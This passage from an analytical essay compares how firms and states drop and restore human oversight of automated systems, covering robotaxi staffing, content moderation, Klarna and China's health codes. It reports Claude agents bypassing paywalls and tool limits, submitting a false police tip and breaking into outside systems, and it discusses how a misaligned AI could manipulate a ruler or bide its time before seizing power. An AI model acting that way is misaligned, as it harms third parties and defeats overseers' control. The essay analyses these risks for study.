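|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai, early 2024 | 3 | Cars that one remote assistant covers |
| Pony.ai, early 2025 | Up to 20 | Cars that one remote assistant covers |
| Pony.ai, plan for end of 2025 | 30 | Cars that one remote assistant covers |
| Waymo, February 2026 | About 43 | Whole fleet, including parked cars, per assistant on duty |
| Pony.ai, mid-2026 | About 33 | Cars per person in daily operations, apparently including charging and cleaning |

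Waymo may not be the most thinly staffed company, although it appears to be, with about 70 assistants on duty at a time for 3,000 cars. If fewer than 1,400 of those cars were driving at a given moment, Waymo had more staff per moving car than Pony.ai, which had one assistant for every 20 cars. Waymo's assistants work about 11,800 hours a week in total and its cars provide over 400,000 rides a week, so the assistants could give each ride less than two minutes of attention on average, even if they never took a break.

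Oversight does not necessarily get worse when each person supervises more cars. Tiancheng Lou, Pony.ai's chief technology officer, said on the *First Quarter 2025 Earnings Conference Call* (2025) that the cars now understand traffic police gestures and that staff no longer need to check whether passengers have got in. The company also said it pays about half the usual insurance premium for a taxi with a human driver, which suggests that insurers see few claims.

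What a remote worker can see and do matters more for oversight. In practice, Waymo's assistants help the cars more than they oversee them. They don't watch the cars continuously but answer when a car asks, and the car can reject their advice. A car that misreads a situation without noticing will presumably not ask, so the assistant never learns of the mistake. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some American staff can make a stopped car creep forward at 2 miles an hour, but had never done so outside training.

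The Chinese Ministry of Transport's *(Trial) Guidelines on Transportation Safety Services for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) require a safety officer on board most self-driving taxis. Cities may let "fully autonomous" taxis run with remote officers instead, with at least one officer for every three cars, and the officers must be able to take control in an emergency. Pony.ai's figure for early 2024 was one assistant for every three cars, exactly the minimum. A year later it had nearly seven times as many cars per assistant, and Lou described the assistants as giving suggestions "rather than direct intervention control".

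That may not be the open breach it appears to be, because the guidelines are a trial version and Chinese taxi pilot programs operate under permits from individual cities, which may have set other terms. It does show that the number a ministry set did not hold back the cost-cutting for long.

The United States has no federal standard. For *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff step in, and all seven refused to say. The report also describes a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after a remote assistant gave it wrong information, which casts doubt on the companies' assurance that their cars ignore dangerous advice. Markey is a critic of the industry, but the refusals are a matter of record. Without figures on how often remote staff step in, outsiders cannot tell whether American staffing ratios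 are generous or reckless.

### When regulators stepped in

On 11 November 2026 California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways after two incidents (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Highway 101, and another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The department found that the cars kept entering construction zones despite earlier corrections. Waymo replied that nobody was hurt in the construction incident.

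California's ban applies only to freeways, so Waymo still runs on city streets. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the ban lasts until the company corrects the problems. Waymo then stopped freeway rides nationwide, including in states where California has no authority. It had offered them in five areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) reports that this was the second freeway halt of the year.

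China's larger intervention followed a larger failure on the evening of 31 March 2026, when about 100 of Baidu's taxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, some of them on a fast ring road. A July article on the Chinese news site ifeng (2026) attributes this to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars fall back on stopping where they were. It reports that one passenger spent nearly two hours on an elevated road, that the emergency button brought no help, and that traffic police carried out the rescue.

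A staffing ratio that works on an ordinary day can fail badly when every car needs help at once. Baidu's ratio is not public. One assistant for every 20 cars would have meant five assistants for 100 stalled taxis, and the ministry's ratio of one for every three would have meant 33.

Baidu suspended its Wuhan service the next day. In April the central government also stopped issuing new permits for driverless cars, so no company in the country could add taxis or enter a new city, according to unnamed sources cited in The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026). The government had also stopped issuing permits in late 2024, after Wuhan residents protested that Baidu's taxis would take drivers' jobs. San Vicente's *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (2026) reported in July that permits were available again.

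The Chinese state can therefore halt the spread of unsupervised driving nationwide, as it did for about three months, while California could restrict one company on one kind of road. The state can also use orders to speed that spread. But an order is less complete than it sounds. Pony.ai's fleet grew from 1,159 cars in February to about 2,000 by mid-year, during a freeze that supposedly stopped companies from adding any. The new cars may be abroad or waiting for permits, or the freeze may have had exceptions.

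The public learned much less in China than in California. California named the company, the roads and the reasons six days after the restriction took effect. China's ministries did not answer questions about the freeze, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately confirm it. Wuhan's transport bureau promised to publish its findings. By September the cars had returned to a few outlying districts, but according to the Chinese site FintecDaily (2026), Baidu still had not disclosed what caused the failure or how the company had fixed it.

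None of these reports mentions a regulator putting safety drivers back in the cars, and China's response, if anything, went the other way. According to the July article on ifeng, the final draft of a new national standard requires a car to cope by itself when its connection or remote assistance fails. *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (Cheng, 2026) reports that the government introduced the standard in August and that it takes effect on 1 July, presumably in 2027. The standard is a sensible fix for what happened in Wuhan, but it also makes the remote staff easier to do without.

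### Companies under both pressures

Chinese self-driving taxi companies face both commercial and state pressure, and the two sometimes conflict. Few governments have promoted self-driving cars as hard as China's, but it has twice stopped their expansion when problems on the streets became political. A company that wants to grow must cut staff costs without embarrassing the officials who issue its permits.

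Market competition seems to remove oversight faster when a newcomer is trying to catch up. Hello, a bicycle-sharing company that moved into taxis, had been running a trial in Zhuzhou for only a few weeks when one of its cars ran over two pedestrians in December 2025. A person familiar with the matter told The Wire China that a hasty launch was partly to blame, because Hello had bought cars from Baidu without the data or experience to run them safely. The cause was still unclear, and a wet road may have contributed.

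Baidu shifted its emphasis from the state towards the market. According to the July article on ifeng, its managers used to chase test mileage and permit numbers, which officials count, and now chase gross profit. If that is right, the Wuhan failure has put Baidu, which has idle cars, under more pressure to save money on the people who watch them.

### Moderators and censors

Social media platforms decide millions of times a day whether a post stays up. Software makes most of these decisions, and human moderators handle appeals, borderline cases and whatever the software misses.

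The pandemic gave an early sign of how quickly a platform can do without human moderators. In spring 2020 YouTube sent moderators home and let software remove more videos without human review. It removed about 11 million videos between April and June, roughly twice as many as in the previous quarter. Users appealed about 320,000 of the removals, and YouTube reversed about half of those. As with health insurance appeals, that reversal rate is weak evidence about the removals that users didn't appeal.

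Later cuts had more to do with money. After Elon Musk bought Twitter, now X, in October 2022, it dismissed about half its employees. Australia's online safety regulator found that by May 2023 the company's directly employed moderators had fallen from 107 to 51, while its contractors, who do most of the moderation, had fallen from 2,613 to 2,305. The total fell by about 13%, much less than headlines implied. One owner ordered these cuts inside a private company, and AI had little to do with them.

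TikTok's job cuts involved AI. The company cut nearly 500 jobs in Malaysia in October 2024, many of them in moderation. In 2025 it planned to replace about 150 moderators in Berlin, and that August it put hundreds of jobs in London at risk. TikTok said at the time that automation found and removed over 85% of the content taken down for breaking its rules.

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, has had to do the opposite at home. In April 2018 regulators shut down its popular joke app for vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to increase the company's review staff from 6,000 to 10,000. Kuaishou, a rival video platform, announced an increase from 2,000 to 5,000 the same month.

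Rules then made such staffing normal. In January 2019 a government-backed industry association told short-video platforms to review every video before publishing it and to employ at least one reviewer for every 1,000 new videos a day. Regulations that came into force in March 2020 require platforms to employ professional staff in proportion to their size. Under the 2019 standard, a platform with ten million new videos a day would need 10,000 reviewers. Each would have about 29 seconds per video in an eight-hour shift, so meeting the standard does not guarantee careful review.

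These figures are too different to compare speed. The Western figures describe staff cuts at particular offices between 2022 and 2025, while the Chinese figures are staffing promises from 2018 and a staffing minimum from 2019. Chinese platforms also use software for the first pass of review and may have quietly cut staff since then, so their current headcount is less clear than the direction of the rules.

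Chinese platforms have more reason than American ones to keep human moderators because they face harsher penalties. American law protects platforms from most liability for what their users post, so a company risks little beyond its reputation when it misses a harmful post that a moderator would have caught. In China, a company can lose its app over one forbidden post. Software is also worst at catching the posts the authorities fear most, because people invent new words and images to evade censors.

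The Chinese state, however, keeps human censors to catch forbidden posts that get past the software, and they do little to protect users whose posts the software deletes by mistake. Missing a forbidden post can end a platform, while deleting a harmless one has almost no consequences for it, so reviewers lean towards deletion, just as the police officer in the earlier example leaned towards arrest. European law instead tries to protect users by forbidding large platforms to settle complaints by automated means alone.

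### Which decisions go unsupervised first

A firm gives up human review most readily when it makes many small decisions and the people harmed are not its customers. Content moderation fits this pattern closely, because advertisers pay the platform and the people whose posts it wrongly removes do not. Cigna's batch refusals of claims fit too, since each claim was small and few patients appealed.

Taxis are a partial exception. Companies removed the drivers even though the passengers are customers and everyone can see a crash. Removing the driver saves a large part of the cost of a ride. The companies could also count crashes over millions of miles before they removed anyone, whereas no insurer knows how many of its refusals were wrong. Because crashes are visible, companies removed drivers gradually, and regulators stepped in quickly when something went wrong.

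An agency gives up human review most readily when its superiors judge it by the number of decisions it makes and the people affected cannot reach those superiors. This was true of welfare debts in Australia and detentions in Xinjiang, though the Australians eventually got a hearing in court. Officials keep human reviewers, or at least keep monitoring the system, where a mistake would embarrass the leadership, as happened when 100 driverless taxis blocked roads in Wuhan.

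The stakes are therefore higher with states, even where markets remove oversight faster. Firms can refuse payments, remove posts and occasionally hit someone with a car, but only states can lawfully detain or bomb people. In two months, Cigna's doctors refused about 19 claims for every person whom officials in southern Xinjiang sent to a camp in the one week that the leaked bulletin covers. The week did more harm if sending someone to a camp is worse than refusing 19 claims for cheap procedures, which hardly anyone would dispute. These are two of the worst known cases, so they are better evidence of how bad each system can get than of its ordinary decisions.

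Decisions may be least protected when neither customers nor rulers care about them. In September 2020 the Chinese magazine *Renwu* described how food-delivery platforms' software kept shortening couriers' deadlines, leading riders to run red lights to meet them. Customers liked quick meals, and no official's career depended on those deadlines. The article caused an outcry, and in July 2021 seven government bodies told the platforms to stop using the "strictest algorithm" to judge their couriers.

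## Restoring oversight, and the danger from a misaligned AI if it stays removed

After a magazine article described the shrinking deadlines of couriers in China, ten months passed before the government issued an order to the delivery platforms. Before an organisation starts checking its AI again, someone has to notice the harm, and someone with authority has to decide to act. The organisation then needs enough people for the new checks to work. Firms and states can fail at any of these steps, and a misaligned AI could interfere with all of them.

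### Why Klarna hired people again

In 2023 Klarna, a Swedish buy-now-pay-later company, set out to replace as many of its employees as it could with AI. According to Gizmodo, it froze hiring, shrank from 3,800 employees to 2,000, and claimed that chatbots were handling two-thirds of its customer service conversations. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company was recruiting people again. PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service* quotes him saying that cost had been "too predominant" a factor and that the result was "lower quality". He wanted customers to know they could always reach a human.

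Siemiatkowski was worried about the brand, and he could reverse the policy without waiting for a court or regulator. But he reversed only part of it. Several thousand human agents had been answering customers all along (heise online's *After AI offensive*). They were outsourced contractors, and Siemiatkowski hoped to replace them with remote workers who log in when they want to. Within two weeks he said that Klarna was not retreating from AI (March, 2025, *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*). In November 2026 the company gave a small group of users an AI assistant for shopping, bookings and returns (EconoTimes' *Klarna Opens Its AI Shopping Assistant to a Small Group*).

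A person who answers customers' calls and can change the software's decisions provides some oversight, but only when a customer suspects a mistake. If the software wrongly refuses a shopper credit, she may assume she doesn't qualify.

International Business Times UK's *Firms That Replaced Human Workers With AI Are Now Having to Rehire* (2026) names the carmaker Ford as another firm that is rehiring. *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025) describes an IBM survey which found that only one AI project in four delivered the return it had promised. These firms are rehiring because AI's results disappointed them, and AI has improved a great deal since that survey. As it gets better, fewer customers will complain, and firms will have less reason to bring people back, even if the remaining mistakes are more serious.

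Klarna could also change course easily because its contractors had never left. Suppose an industry once had 10,000 reviewers, and each experienced reviewer can train five new ones a year. If 500 remain, the industry has 3,000 after one year and 18,000 after two. If only 20 remain, it takes four years to get back to 10,000, and if none remain, nobody is left to train new reviewers.

A firm has more trouble noticing the problem when customers don't complain about its errors. The invented insurer, which pays $3 a claim for review, would want its reviewers back if the AI's error rate rose above 3%. Suppose the rate climbs to 4%, but only one wronged claimant in ten complains. Managers then see complaints about 0.4% of claims and do nothing. They could pay reviewers $3,000 to check 1,000 claims chosen at random. If the reviewers caught half the errors, as before, they would find about 20. Managers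 could then work out that restoring review would save $1 million a year on a million claims. A firm that wants to know its error rate can therefore find out cheaply. At an error rate of 2%, though, the same audit would give the insurer no financial reason to restore review, even though society would be better off with it.

Lawsuits and regulators can make up for that difference, but how quickly they do so varies widely. Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and 15 months later a judge had decided only which of their claims could go ahead. California barred Waymo from freeways soon after the company's cars drove into a construction closure, because everyone could see what had happened.

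### Anthropic's agents on real websites

Some firms fail to notice for a long time even when they log everything. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of action that its Claude models took on the internet when they should not have:

- They exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
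- They submitted a sensitive form on a real website.
- They worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee.
- They used link-shortening services to get past limits in the tool they browse with.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies in the United States. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Paywall To Pull Georgia Vote-Count Data Without Authorisation* reports that in one case, a model obtained a token to query a dashboard of Georgia vote totals that normally costs money. The model did not touch voter registration records.

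On 18 July, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. One was a Philadelphia police page about unsolved murders, where the model submitted a form saying that it might have information about a case. Anthropic took more than two months to discover this, according to *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026). The police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, 81 days after it was submitted. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded to them, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports.

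The company had already missed a more serious incident, in which Claude broke into a real outside system. In July it searched about 141,000 records of cybersecurity tests and found three such break-ins. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the search overlooked one set of records. Employees noticed the gap in August, while gathering material to share with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and found a fourth break-in, which had happened in January. In all four cases the testers had told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a faulty setup had connected it to the real internet.

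Anthropic then searched 481 million records. Software picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. People would have needed about 380 staff-years to read them at five minutes each. The search found no further cases as serious, but a model from the same family as the models under investigation did most of the reading.

The company responded quickly once it knew. Its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a new automated check that blocks attempts to escape a test environment, ends the task and alerts a person. In October it also switched off live internet access for all internal evaluations (Southern, 2026, *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*). The suspension lasts until Anthropic is confident it can monitor and control its agents, according to *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів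 на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026).

Switching off internet access limits what an unsupervised agent can reach, so unlike putting a reviewer back, it works even if nobody is watching. It applies only to Anthropic's own tests, and its customers' agents still use the internet.

The UK AI Security Institute, a state body that tests models for the British government, adopted the same remedy. It used to give models internet access by default in its cybersecurity tests. In nine of 43 runs, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. The institute reported the incident publicly in August and no longer gives models internet access by default (Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026)).

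Market pressure did not stop either correction, but it seems to have limited how far Anthropic would go. The company paused some training and moved teams to security work, and those teams had to meet set criteria before returning to their old jobs. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI is stopping. Anthropic judged the October cases to have had "minimal" impact but withheld the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request, so outsiders can't easily check that judgement. It did tell the affected agencies and the White House, and IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the disclosure led to a White House directive telling AI firms to secure their systems.

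### How China ended zero-covid

China's health codes show how an autocracy can keep using a bad automated system for years and then drop it almost overnight. From early 2020, an app gave each person a green, yellow or red code, which could determine whether they could travel, enter a shop or leave home. The codes followed fixed rules and needed little AI. The app gave some people red codes by mistake, and they went into quarantine without a clear explanation or a workable way to appeal. Local officials could also misuse the codes, as they reportedly did to stop bank depositors in Henan from travelling to a protest.

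Anastasopoulos and Lian call the swing that followed "threshold whiplash". In October 2022 a protester hung banners from a bridge in Beijing denouncing the country's leader. In November people in several cities held up blank sheets of paper, criticising the government without any words to censor. On 7 December the central government announced the largest easing of controls since the pandemic began. Most public places stopped asking for codes, and officials who had spoken of a "people's war" now stressed that the virus had weakened.

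Local officials, whom Beijing judged on keeping order, probably delayed this by hiding complaints. Suppose reports of wrong codes have to pass through five levels of officials, and each level passes on 70% of them. The leadership hears of about 17%. If it acts once it has heard of 10,000 wrong codes, about 60,000 people will have received one by then. If each level passes on 90%, the number falls to about 17,000 people. If newspapers were free to print complaints, the leadership could learn of them without relying on these officials.

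The same example suggests that correction comes suddenly because, by the time the leadership reacts, many more people are angry than it knew about, and a small adjustment no longer satisfies them. Sudden change also does harm, because nobody below the leadership has had permission to prepare for it. When China dropped its controls, only about 40% of people over 80 had received a booster vaccine.

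There were other causes too. The virus had become milder and harder to contain, the controls were damaging the economy, and China's leaders had publicly committed to zero-covid. The case therefore can't show how much of the delay came from censorship.

### Comparing the corrections

| | How the problem came to light | Who decided | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Klarna | Poor service that customers could see | The chief executive | Customers can ask for a person, but AI still handles much of the work |
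| Anthropic | A search of its own logs | The company | Automated alerts to a person, and no live internet in internal tests |
| China's health codes | Street protests and economic strain | The national leadership | Most places stopped checking codes, and police detained some protesters |

China, the autocracy among these cases, was not clearly slower to act. It kept its health codes for nearly three years, while democratic Australia ran Robodebt for more than four. Klarna took about two years to change its mind, and Anthropic took about seven months to find the January break-in. All of these organisations eventually acted, so these cases don't show how many others never noticed a problem or never cared.

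A state hierarchy can reverse a policy everywhere at once when its leaders decide to. Beijing's announcement applied to the whole country, whereas Siemiatkowski could hire people only for Klarna, and his rivals could ignore him. But a reversal by order can leave people without redress. After losing in court, Australia's government refunded the money and held a public inquiry. China relaxed its controls while suppressing discussion of the protests, and people wrongly locked in quarantine could not sue anyone.

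China's leaders also learned how angry people were from crowds in the street, which officials could not hide by leaving them out of a report. If AI systems wrote the reports and controlled the police, a misaligned AI could distort the reports and help suppress the crowds. A firm has a similar weakness if the AI that made the mistakes also checks the logs for them.

### What it means to lose control of an AI

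An organisation can stop checking its AI and still be in control of it. Klarna gave most of its customer service conversations to chatbots, but its chief executive could take them back. Oversight is harder to restore when nobody can take the work back from the AI.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) surveys several definitions of loss of control. Some describe AI systems operating outside human control, some describe systems that actively undermine it, and others describe a failure of human oversight that leads to disaster. One author in the survey objects that people cannot lose control of AI because they never had it.

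Chin and colleagues change the question from whether people control the AI to whether they can still get what they want. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. A person or group in control needs to be able to do four things:

- It can set goals and change them later.
- It has a working loop in which it senses what is happening, decides what to do and intervenes.
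- It has enough capacity to deal with whatever gets in its way.
- The parts of its system pursue goals that fit with its own.

Human oversight of an AI is roughly a control loop in which people observe what the AI does, decide how to respond, and intervene. A reviewer who signs 300 files a day can still intervene, but she no longer notices what the AI is doing, so the loop is broken. When Anthropic's logs recorded a false tip and nobody read it for two months, the company had a way to observe the AI but no one deciding how to respond.

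Their definition also depends on who is in control and of what, so asking only whether "humans" have lost control misses differences between groups. The Henan officials who turned depositors' health codes red gained control over a protest, while the depositors lost control over where they could go and Beijing lost some control over its own disease policy. Similarly, an insurer may get exactly the profit it wants from an AI whose refusals its claimants cannot change.

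Chin and colleagues define loss of control so broadly that it covers both a badly run call centre and a hostile takeover. They accept that people have been losing control in this sense for a long time, and that AI far short of superintelligence can cause it. Stix and colleagues, whom Chin and colleagues cite, separate such cases better by sorting them by severity and persistence.

### One ruler to manipulate

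The historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that an AI could seize power more easily in a dictatorship than in a democracy. In an interview published as Spotmedia's *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he says that an AI need only manipulate "a single paranoid individual" to take over an authoritarian state. If it manipulated an American president, it might still face Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors, the media, large companies and campaign groups. His argument has three premises:

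1. In a dictatorship, whoever controls what the ruler believes controls the state.
2. In a democracy, several other bodies could notice and stop a leader whom an AI had manipulated.
3. Rulers will give AI enough influence over their information for the manipulation to work.

The first premise fits history fairly well. Harari points out that Roman emperors and Soviet premiers had the most to fear from their subordinates, who could overthrow them or turn them into puppets. China's Ming emperors had the same problem, because the secretaries who drafted their replies gained much of the emperors' power. But officials who can delay or refuse orders could also protect the state from a manipulated ruler, unless he has replaced them with AI.

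A foreign government may also resist a captured dictatorship, as Congress might resist a captured president. The danger therefore depends on which state is captured, since many neighbours could contain a small country without nuclear weapons.

### Whether other bodies would notice

Suppose, for illustration, that an AI has a 30% chance of misleading any one person or institution. It would then have a 30% chance of capturing a dictatorship, where it only has to mislead the dictator. In a democracy it has to mislead the president and four other bodies, any one of which could stop it. If the five attempts are independent, it succeeds about 0.24% of the time, so the dictatorship is more than 120 times as likely to be captured.

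The attempts may not be independent, because congressional staff, law firms and newsrooms already use AI to summarise documents, and a few companies supply most of the leading models. If one flaw in a shared model has a 10% chance of misleading all five bodies at once, the AI succeeds about 10% of the time, and the democracy is only about three times safer.

Institutions can use the same model without depending on it if they have at least one source of information that the model doesn't filter, and people who would lose something by ignoring that source. In court, the two sides have opposite interests, so a lawyer who can win by exposing a false document has reason to look past the model's summary. A journalist can phone a witness directly.

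The recent incidents offer some support for Harari here. Philadelphia's tip site had marked the false tip as spam long before Anthropic knew the tip existed. Anthropic found the fourth break-in only because it was preparing records for an outside evaluator. In the dispute over military use of Claude, a federal judge temporarily blocked the president's order within weeks. But none of these institutions faced an AI that was trying to deceive it, so the incidents are weak evidence of how they would handle one that was. Anthropic's search of its own records is also a warning, because there was too much for people to read and Claude had to do most of it. Courts and newspapers may soon face the same problem.

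### Whether a suspicious ruler would trust the AI

Harari himself thinks dictators should fear AI, since it could turn out to be stronger than they are and beyond their control. If dictators agree with him, they will keep AI away from important decisions, and the third premise fails.

Elected leaders may be less careful than dictators because they worry less about coups. If four democracies in five let AI filter what their institutions know, but only one dictatorship in five lets it filter what the ruler knows, the figures above imply that the chance of capture is about 8% for a democracy and 6% for a dictatorship. These numbers are invented, but they show that dictatorships can be easier to capture without being more likely to be captured, because the likelihood also depends on how many of them let AI filter information.

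Suspicion may not protect a ruler, for two reasons. The least secure rulers have the most to gain from replacing disloyal officials, so they may accept the risk. And a paranoid ruler doesn't have to trust an AI very much to be manipulated by it. He already believes that his generals are plotting, so a steady supply of plausible evidence could be enough to turn him against the honest ones. A ruler could protect himself by keeping human informants who report separately from the AI. By Harari's count, Romania's secret police had about 40,000 agents and 400,000 informers. Replacing them with cameras and software would save a great deal of money, but it would also remove nearly everyone who could tell the ruler that the software was wrong.

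### Losing control without a takeover

Courts, legislatures and newspapers guard against someone seizing power, but they are less suited to dealing with thousands of firms that each lawfully decide to stop checking their AI. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could gradually lose influence over the economy in this way, and Chin and colleagues argue that people can lose control without any AI gaining it.

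Once competing firms have removed human oversight, any of them could restore it by rehiring reviewers, as Klarna did, but a firm that did so alone would pay for them while its rivals didn't. Qualified reviewers might also no longer be available. There would be no manipulated leader to expose and no single decision for a court to overturn. If the firms' AI systems were also misaligned in similar ways, their combined effect could be large even if each firm saw only small oddities in its own results.

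A government can solve part of this problem by requiring every firm to restore review at the same time. An autocrat could give that order faster than a parliament could pass a law. The concentration of power that makes a dictatorship easier to capture therefore also helps it reverse a gradual loss of oversight, provided the ruler learns of the loss and wants to reverse it. A democracy has more people who might raise the alarm, but firms that profit from unchecked AI can lobby against the law.

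Gradual loss of oversight is at least easier to notice early. Programmers, patients and customers encounter unchecked AI every day and can complain, whereas the public would see little of what an AI told a ruler in private.

### Speed and danger

How quickly an organisation drops its checks is a poor guide to how dangerous the result is. Suppose insurers stop reviewing 100 million claims a year, the AI gets 1% of them wrong, and each error costs $1,000. The harm comes to $1 billion a year. Now suppose a government gives an AI control of a military system, with a 0.1% chance each year of a disaster costing $1 trillion. The harm also averages $1 billion a year. The insurers' errors would produce complaints every week, but the military system would most likely run for 50 years without a disaster, and its operators could cite that record to argue against restoring human checks.

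The risk is greater with a misaligned AI, because the chance of disaster may rise over time. If the AI is waiting to act until it has enough authority to succeed, years of good behaviour are poor evidence that it is safe, and they encourage people to give it more authority.

Anthropic attributes most of its October cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude worked around a restriction to finish a task when it should have stopped. Anthropic did not intend this behavior, but the misalignment was mild because the model was still working to complete the task it had been given. The 81-day delay did little harm because the agent had only a web form to fill in. The same delay could be disastrous with an agent able to copy itself to other computers or disable the logs.

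Some of the most dangerous unsupervised AI may be inside the firms that develop it, where competition is intense and the systems are most capable. Those firms also supply governments. If a model with a hidden aim passed testing at one of them, the next release could put it in a ministry, an army and thousands of insurers at once, regardless of how long each had kept its human reviewers.
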